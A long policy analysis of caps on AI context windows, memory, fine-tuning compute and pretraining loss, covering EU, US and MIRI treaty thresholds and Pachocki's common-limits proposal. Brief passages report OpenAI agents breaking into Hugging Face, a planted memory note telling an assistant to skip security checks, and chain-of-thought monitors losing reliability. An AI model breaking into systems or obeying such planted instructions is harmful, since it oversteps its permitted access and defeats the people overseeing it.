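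The hardest task required comparing nearly every pair of lines. A list of 1,000 lines contains 499,500 pairs, and doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. At 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its context window, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of correct pairs it found with the share of its answers that were correct. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may do better, but the number of pairs will still grow at the same rate.

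Limiting the context window to 32,000 tokens would prevent a model from searching a million tokens at once, which models do well, but would make no difference to comparing pairs, which GPT-5 could not do even within that limit.

A long context window also lets a model learn from examples in its prompt, without notes or training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this by giving DeepSeek-V3.1 all the training examples for a task, or as many as would fit. Its AppWorld score rose from 42.4% to 46.0%, and its average on the financial tests rose from 69.1% to 69.6%. The playbook raised the same scores by 17.0 and 12.8 points, so the lessons the model drew from its practice helped much more than the examples themselves.

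The examples in that experiment were correct. Suzgun and colleagues instead filled the prompt with every earlier problem and the model's answer, right or wrong. On the 2024 AIME, this raised Claude's score from 23.3% to 26.7% and lowered GPT-4o's from 20.0% to 13.3%.

On the help desk, a window of 128,000 tokens holds 160 old conversations of 800 tokens each, or 1,280 lessons of 100 tokens each. A window of 16,000 tokens would hold only 20 conversations or 160 lessons. An operator limited to the smaller window would presumably drop the conversations first, and the results above suggest that this would do little harm.

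The price of long prompts also doesn't discourage operators from using them, because the company running the model can store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when later requests begin the same way. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their playbook on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, this reuse covered 91.8% of the input tokens and cut the input bill by 82.6%.

### Working past the window

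A system can also handle far more text than its context window holds. The simplest method is compaction, in which the model replaces what it has read with a summary when the window is nearly full, then continues. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 alone scored zero because the documents did not fit in its window. An agent that summarised as it read, using a smaller model for the summaries, scored 70.5%.

Summaries work when most of the text is irrelevant. On the pair-comparison task, where nearly every line matters, the summarising agent scored 0.1, the same as GPT-5 alone. A cap on the context window would therefore still limit a system that had no way around it other than summarising.

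Another method is to leave the text in a file and let the model search it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenCode both scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus when the documents were in the prompt, but Claude Code scored 84% when they were in a file. Operators ordinarily put documents in files when using coding agents, so they could bypass a cap on context window size without trying.

Splitting the work among several calls to the model goes further. In the method that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab propose, the user's text never enters the main model's window as a whole. The steps are:

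1. The software stores the text under a name in a programming environment and tells the model only how long it is, how it begins and how to get at the rest.
2. The model writes code that looks at parts of the text and cuts it into pieces.
3. The code calls a language model on each piece, often inside a loop, and stores the answers under other names.
4. The main model sees a short extract of the results, then writes more code or gives its final answer.

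For a 10-million-token text split into 20,000-token pieces, one loop makes 500 calls, none of which needs a large context window. With GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls, this method scored 91.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. On the pair-comparison task, it scored 58.0, or 76.0 when the calls could make further calls, up to three levels deep.

It was also fairly cheap, averaging $0.99 per BrowseComp-Plus question, while having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. Some runs cost far more than the typical one because the model struggled to find an answer. Weaker models benefit less. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, scored only 23.1 on the pairs, and extra levels didn't help because the model made more mistakes in its code.

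Operators can train a small model to do this better. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working this way on unrelated tasks, and Qwen3-8B's scores on four kinds of long task rose by a median of 28%. A small amount of training could therefore make a cap on the context window less effective.

The method can help even when the input is short. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many connected steps, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with the method, and 65.6% with the method and hints on how to divide the problems. Most of the gain without hints came from logic and chess. On the mathematics problems, the method without hints lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, so dividing a problem badly can hurt performance.

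These systems make the length of a context window hard to interpret. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such a system as a stack of frames, each holding the text for one part of the problem. The model sees only the top frame. When it finishes that part, it passes the answer to the frame below and discards the rest. An inspector who recorded the longest input to any single call might find no more than 20,000 tokens, even if the system had worked through millions.

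A cap does limit the main model. If its window holds K tokens and each turn adds c tokens, then:

number of turns ≤ K / c

If each turn uses 2,000 tokens, the main model has at most 64 turns in a 128,000-token window and 16 under a cap of 32,000. But a single turn can start a loop with thousands of calls, and the main model can move its notes into the programming environment to make room for more turns. To prevent these workarounds, a rule would have to limit total tokens or calls per request, which amounts to limiting computation per answer.

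### Privacy and readable notes

Limiting how much a system accumulates about people is a better use of size caps than holding back capability. *Mi-Memory* (2026), a memory design for personal assistants, gives the example of a parent who is driving a child to basketball training and asks the car's assistant whether there is anything to check. To answer well, the assistant combines a home-camera picture of a bag near the door, a calendar entry, the car's route and the family's earlier corrections. A thief with access to the same records could learn when the house is empty and where the child is on Tuesdays.

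Pu and colleagues cite research showing that an assistant's stored interactions can expose private information. If the assistant can store only a little, a leak exposes less, and the operator has to decide what is worth keeping. This limit also helps protect business secrets, since an assistant working inside a company can collect passwords, prices and plans as easily as customers' addresses.

Even a small store can hold a lot of sensitive data. A file of 20,000 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes, can hold the names and phone numbers of 2,000 customers at 40 bytes each. A rule that deleted personal details after 30 days, or prohibited storing certain kinds, would protect customers more directly than a size cap. The cap would still be a useful backstop if the software enforcing the rule missed something.

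A cap can also keep the notes short enough for someone to read. At 240 words a minute, reading takes:

| Text | Tokens | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One day of the assistant's notes | 4,000 | 13 minutes |
| A store capped at 20,000 tokens | 20,000 | About 1 hour |
| One year of notes | 1.46 million | 76 hours |
| One day of customer conversations | 2 million | 104 hours |

The 20,000-token cap would not prevent the accuracy gain on AppWorld, which came from 18,282 tokens of notes. But one employee could check the whole of a store within the cap in an hour, and might well notice an instruction to skip security checks, like the one in the Hyperagents experiment.

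The format of a memory store matters as much as its length. One version of *Mi-Memory* keeps its notes as plain text in Git, a program that records changes to files. A reviewer can read only what has changed since yesterday, see where each entry came from, and restore an earlier version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that separate entries also make it easier to delete one customer's details on request, although Tallam's experiment suggests that some of the deleted details' influence may survive in other notes.

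A tight cap on memory size could make the notes harder to read, because abbreviations and dense shorthand save space but are harder for a reviewer to interpret than for the model. A rule meant to keep a memory store readable would have to require plain language as well as limit the store's length.

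## Compute thresholds in law and treaty proposals

Training compute is the only input to AI development for which legislators have set numerical thresholds. These thresholds apply to whole models, and crossing one triggers reporting and testing requirements, not a ban. MIRI's proposed treaty, however, would ban large training runs. Some of these rules also cover training after a model's release, which makes them the closest precedent for a cap on small updates.

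### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Act's definition has no compute threshold, so the European Commission set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written descriptions into images or video. The developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

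The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because training a model with a billion weights on a lot of data typically takes about that much compute. It thought listing the abilities that make a model general-purpose would be unworkable. The number is only a guide, however. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can meet it with less than 10²³.

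Two of the Commission's own examples show that the threshold is a rough measure of capability. A language model with 3.8 billion weights, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and falls below the threshold. A model with 600 million weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens, used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and falls above it, although the larger model is very likely more capable.

The second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, creates the presumption of systemic risk. It is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that level to rise as models improve, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP until someone amends it.

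Developers have to estimate their compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. They may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. A company that crosses the threshold can argue for an exemption on the grounds that its model is not among the most advanced, but not on the grounds that its safeguards make the model safe enough.

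The Commission has been able to enforce these rules for only a few months, since 2 August 2026. It can now fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

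### When a modified model counts as new

Pretraining the help-desk assistant's model took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so it is probably a general-purpose model under the guidelines, and the company that pretrained it has a provider's duties. If the internet provider got the model from that company, it takes on those duties only if its fine-tuning counts as making a new model.

Under the Commission's basic test, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because these effects are hard to judge, the Commission added the criterion that the modification should use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

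With the usual formula for training compute, the model's size cancels out:

(6 × parameters × new tokens) / (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

For full fine-tuning, the criterion therefore amounts to a limit on tokens. The Commission wanted a relative limit because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number of FLOP would have treated large and small models differently.

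The assistant was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, so the internet provider would have to fine-tune it on 5 trillion to cross the threshold. At 2 million tokens a night, that would take about 6,800 years. To cross the threshold within a year, the provider would need 13.7 billion tokens a night, or about 17 million conversations. With a low-rank adapter, which takes about two thirds of the computation, crossing it at 2 million tokens a night would take more than 10,000 years.

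A firm that doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's compute uses a fallback limit. If the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. For a model above the relevant threshold, the fallback is always stricter than a third of the true figure. In the help desk example it is about seven times stricter, so the provider has a reason to find out how much compute the original model used.

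The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the criterion is deliberately high, so that most fine-tuning falls outside it. The Commission is probably right to expect a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but a much smaller one can do so too. The *s1* run, which nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics competition, used so little compute that 250,000 such runs would together stay under the limit.

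Further work on a model by the company that pretrained it, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, states that later training by the original provider never creates a new model. The compute used in that training still counts toward the model's total, which the Commission tells developers to track throughout the lifecycle and report to it if the total reaches 10²⁵. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also keep reassessing that risk.

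The same nightly training could fall under either rule, depending on which company did it. When a firm fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. The treatment of repeated updates by a downstream firm is less clear, because the criterion refers to "the modification", which could mean one night's training or all training since the firm obtained the model. The help desk is far below the limit on either reading, but a nightly cap would have to specify which one applies.

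### Thresholds in the United States

American rules have mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models above that threshold to report to the government. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards the total. At the end of 2024, they knew of no model that had crossed the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

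In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. The fine-tuning threshold is 30% of the main one, close to the third that the European Commission chose a year later. Fine-tuning a model originally trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations apparently would not have counted. In his veto message, Newsom asked whether the law should look at the cost and amount of computation or at a system's actual risks.

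A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but counts the total compute used in the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The executive order had left open whether this later compute counted. The largest developers above the threshold must publish a safety framework, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.

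New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no separate rule for fine-tuning, but it covered a model distilled from a covered one if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It has a start date of 1 January 2027.

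### A treaty that also controls algorithms

MIRI's draft treaty has the strictest thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors could monitor and pause them. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The coalition would also ban post-training (the training that follows pretraining) above 10²³ FLOP. People could still use models that predate the treaty and post-train them up to that limit.

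A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both near the frontier in 2025, used roughly four and five times as much compute, respectively. MIRI deliberately set its 10²⁴ FLOP threshold below existing models because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

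MIRI's explanation of the limits leaves unclear whether the post-training cap is cumulative. It allows people to post-train an old model "up to" the cap, which suggests a total for each model, but its summary prohibits post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which could apply to each run separately. If the cap applied to each run, a developer could do eleven runs of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, a total of 1.09 × 10²³, without declaring any of them, because each would fall below the 10²² monitoring threshold. A cumulative cap would forbid this, but inspectors would still need a way to detect the runs.

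The post-training limit is harder to enforce than the limit on whole training runs because a small cluster can reach it sooner. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rate, they would reach 10²³ in 73 days and 10²² in about a week. MIRI doubts that anyone can reliably monitor a cluster of that size.

The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which no existing compute law does. Compute tracks capability only while training methods stay the same, so inspectors would keep a "whitelist" of algorithms for monitored runs. These runs could use algorithms that existed before the treaty but not newer ones. Scher and colleagues propose detecting forbidden research through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

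MIRI describes this as a gamble on two assumptions. The first is that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods available when the treaty starts. The second is that secret research afterwards will not make 10²² FLOP enough. The second is risky because inspectors would not see which algorithms the smaller runs used. The research restrictions make the threshold more meaningful, but they require policing ideas, which are far harder to count than chips.

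### The thresholds and one help desk

The table shows how long the internet provider could fine-tune its assistant every night before reaching each threshold. It assumes that compute from the nightly runs adds up. The last two rows also assume that the provider pretrained the model itself, so the 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP of pretraining counts towards the total.

| Threshold | Fine-tuning compute needed to reach it (FLOP) | Years of nightly fine-tuning |
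|---|---|---|
| MIRI's monitoring line | 10²² | 285 |
| EU fallback for an unknown original | 3.3 × 10²² | 950 |
| MIRI's post-training cap | 10²³ | 2,900 |
| EU one-third criterion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 6,800 |
| EU systemic-risk line | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 265,000 |
| California's SB 53 | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 million |

None of these thresholds was meant to cover a help desk, so it would be unfair to fault them for leaving it out. But even the lowest threshold in the table is about 2,200 times the compute used in *s1*, which is too large a gap to close by adjusting the thresholds.

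### The same number buys more each year

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model over time. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years:

compute needed for the same capability = original compute / gᵗ

MIRI cites an estimated gain of about threefold a year and adds that newer data suggest a faster rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. It uses a statistical model that places many benchmarks on one scale to compare AI models that had never taken the same tests.

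Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023. A capability that required 10²⁶ FLOP at that time would require 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later at the threefold annual rate, and 4.6 × 10²³ at the sixfold rate. These rates are averages, and progress on a particular skill or size of model may be slower. Even at the threefold rate, the compute required falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as well as the American one.

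The treaty would face the same problem before it came into force, which MIRI imagined would take one to two years. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the threefold annual rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match it 15 months later.

More companies can now afford large training runs. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes from its own projections that regulators must either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

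Recommendations for changing the thresholds conflict. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶, while Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American one to 10²⁵. A higher threshold covers few enough models for regulators to examine each one properly, while a lower one keeps efficient models covered. No single threshold can do both when some developers get much more out of their compute than others.

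### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so until recently regulators and researchers had to rely on outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The statement appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which is mainly about a different measure, pretraining loss.

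IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to Anthropic. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that outsiders had generally overestimated its compute and that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could therefore miss capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and McCandlish said that relying on the threshold had left this incident outside regulation.

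According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its compute figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training. SB 53 also counts those stages, and the models would fall below the law's compute threshold even with all of this training included.

But the disclosure covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. If so, a law that regulates a company because of its largest model would still cover Anthropic, but it might not cover a competitor that trained equally well and stopped at 9 × 10²⁵.

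McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably affect it more than most developers. Companies seldom ask for rules that would burden them most, which makes his argument more persuasive.

For treaties, the main worry is secret projects. *backslashN's Shortform* discusses Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances because authorities would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller and better-hidden clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, even with the best methods of 2026. He based this on guesses that the original took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods are three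 times as efficient.

### Ways round the count

Efficiency gains weaken a threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid it. Pistillo and Villalobos looked at techniques a developer could use to avoid a threshold deliberately, and proposed a legal remedy for each.

The simplest way to evade a compute threshold is to stop a training run below it, call the result a finished model, and continue training under the name of fine-tuning. A law that ignores fine-tuning would leave out this extra compute, but some argue that counting all fine-tuning would be impractical because there is so much of it. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, over 80,000 of them versions of Meta's Llama.

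They suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one run or in total. The figure comes from a published scaling law in which a model's error at predicting text shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. The error varies by around 1% by chance, so they look for a fall of 2%, which they can be confident is real:

compute needed / original compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

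A 2% improvement thus takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. For the help desk, that would be about 3,100 years of nightly training.

Pistillo and Villalobos's calculation gives a way to tell disguised pretraining from ordinary fine-tuning, as they intended, but it does not show that smaller updates leave capability unchanged. The scaling law describes general text prediction after more training of the same kind, whereas a small, well-chosen set of worked solutions can greatly improve one skill while barely affecting average text prediction. They acknowledge such exceptions, including a training method that greatly improved a model on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of its pretraining compute.

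Developers can also save compute by using an existing model to train a new one. In one example, a model distilled from the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 took a fiftieth of the compute. In reinforcement learning, a program that learned from already trained programs matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Pistillo and Villalobos use a saving of up to tenfold as a working figure. A company could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student model trained from it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose either regulating every student of a teacher above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for models made this way.

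In model expansion, a developer adds untrained weights to a trained model and then trains the larger network. Published estimates of the compute saved range from 20% to 76%, depending on the method. A developer can also train less and let the model do more computation for each answer, and compute laws generally don't count that computation.

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the European Commission published its guidelines, which deal with some of these cases:

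| Technique | What counts towards the EU's cumulative total |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | All of it |
| Distillation | Generating private training data, including data that the developer discards, but not training the teacher |
| Model expansion | The compute behind the reused weights as well as the new training |
| More computation per answer | Nothing |

The rule counts compute used to generate data even if the developer discards the data. If a developer has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. For a private collection built like the one behind *s1*, the developer would have to count the compute used to generate all 59,000 solutions, although the student model trained on only 1,000. But if the data are publicly available, the compute used to generate them doesn't count, because nobody can easily tell them apart from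 other public text.

The largest remaining gap is that the Commission leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. It had a practical reason, since one teacher may have many students, and counting its full training compute for each would give almost every distilled model a very large total. But a student can still inherit abilities from a model far above the threshold while its own total stays far below it.

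### The reply that thresholds are only a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler want training compute to serve only as an initial filter, and they expect regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. The European Commission likewise calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but keeps it because nothing else is currently as easy to apply.

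The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold can notify the European Commission and contest the classification. This is inconvenient but not a serious burden, so it is a good answer to the objection that thresholds catch harmless models.

Treating a compute threshold as a first filter does less to answer the objection that thresholds miss dangerous models. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not trigger a review of a frontier model trained with half as much compute. The EU can classify a model below its own threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on the Commission's initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but only if someone notices the model. The Commission is unlikely to overlook Anthropic's well-known models, but it could easily overlook one that a small firm had fine-tuned for breaking into networks.

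Regularly updating compute thresholds would help account for more efficient training, but the updates are difficult to automate. An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The amount of compute needed to qualify would have fallen automatically as methods improved. But developers would have had to compare their models on benchmarks, so coverage would have depended on performance instead of inputs. The final bill returned to a fixed number and assigned a state agency to revise it from 2027.

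### Borrowing from compute law for small updates

A cap on small updates could most usefully borrow these laws' rules for what counts and who is responsible. A regulator who limits training after release also has to decide whether nightly runs are counted together, whether rejected training data count, and which company is responsible when one supplies the model and another trains it. The European Commission's answers would need little change, except that they lack a rule on repeated modifications.

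A limit set as a percentage of the original compute also makes sense for systems of different sizes, but any percentage low enough to catch a run like *s1* would also catch the help desk's routine updates within two weeks.

Methods for physically monitoring compute don't transfer well to limits on training updates. Ansari reviews proposals for chips that count their own operations and stop at a set total. Developing these chips would take between 18 months and four years, and putting enough of them into use would take another four years. Their count would still be a poor measure of the help desk's training, because it would include the operations used to answer customers. An inspector would need to know what each operation was for.

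As with compute thresholds, better methods weaken limits on training updates, and they may do so faster when the updates are small. A developer might change its pretraining method once a year, but the internet provider can change its fine-tuning recipe at any time. A cap of 100 gradient steps that was safe with one recipe could be unsafe with the next.

MIRI's remedy for this, freezing the methods, suits a single deployed system much better than the whole world. A regulator could approve a step cap together with the training recipe it applies to, including the learning rate, batch size, adapter settings and training data sources. The provider could then run the approved recipe every night but would need a new test before changing it. An inspector would only have to compare settings files, not police research. The AI Act already leaves room for something similar, because its rule for high-risk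 systems exempts changes documented in advance from a new assessment.

The provider could test such a recipe in advance by running several months of updates on old conversations in a single week. This would show what the recipe does with typical data, but not what happens if next month's customers include a few security researchers who discuss their work in detail.

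## Pretraining loss as a limit

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on, before the model goes through reinforcement learning or any other post-training. As a measure, it falls between an input such as FLOP and a test of the finished system. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss to set limits that all the leading developers would observe.

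### Scoring a prediction

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The software gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. It does this for every token in a text and averages the results:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

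A token to which the model assigned a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the sum, one assigned 10% adds 2.30, and one assigned 100% adds nothing, so lower figures are better. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

The main advantage of limiting loss instead of FLOP is that loss also reflects better training methods and data, which can lower it without extra computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, a 2025 run achieved as much as a 2019 run with 44 times the compute, but a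 FLOP cap would treat 10¹⁹ FLOP runs from the two years as equal.

Patel and Han compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss, because the training data varied. Loss on a fixed text partly depends on how closely the training data resemble it. Adding more code to the training data will usually lower the loss on code, even if the model gets no better at anything else.

### Pachocki's proposal

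In September 2026, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he called for shared safety bars. His November post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that perplexity could help define them. He argues that most AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, so new abilities should mainly follow progress in prediction, whether people or AI systems do the research.

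OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. The table gives some of the results from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), along with the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each implies for the right token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
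| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Under the proposal, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects these monitors to become less reliable. Once a milestone was reached, developers could agree on the next limit and milestone.

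Pachocki concedes that written reasoning does not lower perplexity. It measures the model's immediate guess at each token of a fixed text, so it misses gains that depend on reasoning first. He also doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and accepts that developers may not be testing for them. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a precaution, much like MIRI's treaty threshold, rather than a known boundary between safe and dangerous models.

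How soon such a limit would take effect is also uncertain. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from 0.76 to the range Pachocki mentions would take five or six months at the faster rate and around three years at the slower one.

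The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

### The same loss with different abilities

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve, in the article that also disclosed how little compute most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

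To show what loss leaves out, he compared it with Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic adapted the index from a public one by Epoch AI and added its own benchmarks, so scores on the two are not directly comparable, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. For a rough sense of scale, on Epoch AI's index GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scores 162.5.

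oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, lists these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
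| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

A limit of 0.90 would have allowed GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but blocked GPT-4.5, even though o1 and o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's published chart fits this explanation. *Don't Worry About the Vase* points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

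In 2026, loss began falling much faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in Epoch AI's index or its own. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers: models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at greater length. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores while hardly affecting loss, and the balance between lower loss and better use of tokens has varied among OpenAI's models. This explanation is a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note. But if loss can stay flat while capability rises, then fall quickly without capability speeding up, loss is a poor guide to how much capability will grow in any one year.

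### How to raise a loss on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the loss figure by altering the training setup or the evaluation format. The figure can also differ between developers without anyone trying to manipulate it, because they divide text into tokens in different ways. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes the difference, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting for it would not be hard.

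The choice of text is harder to settle. Each company measures loss on its own code, so people can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, according to oaoage. A common limit would need a common text that no developer had trained on. New writing would work for a while, but the regulator would have to replace it regularly and rerun an old model on each new text to keep the scale consistent.

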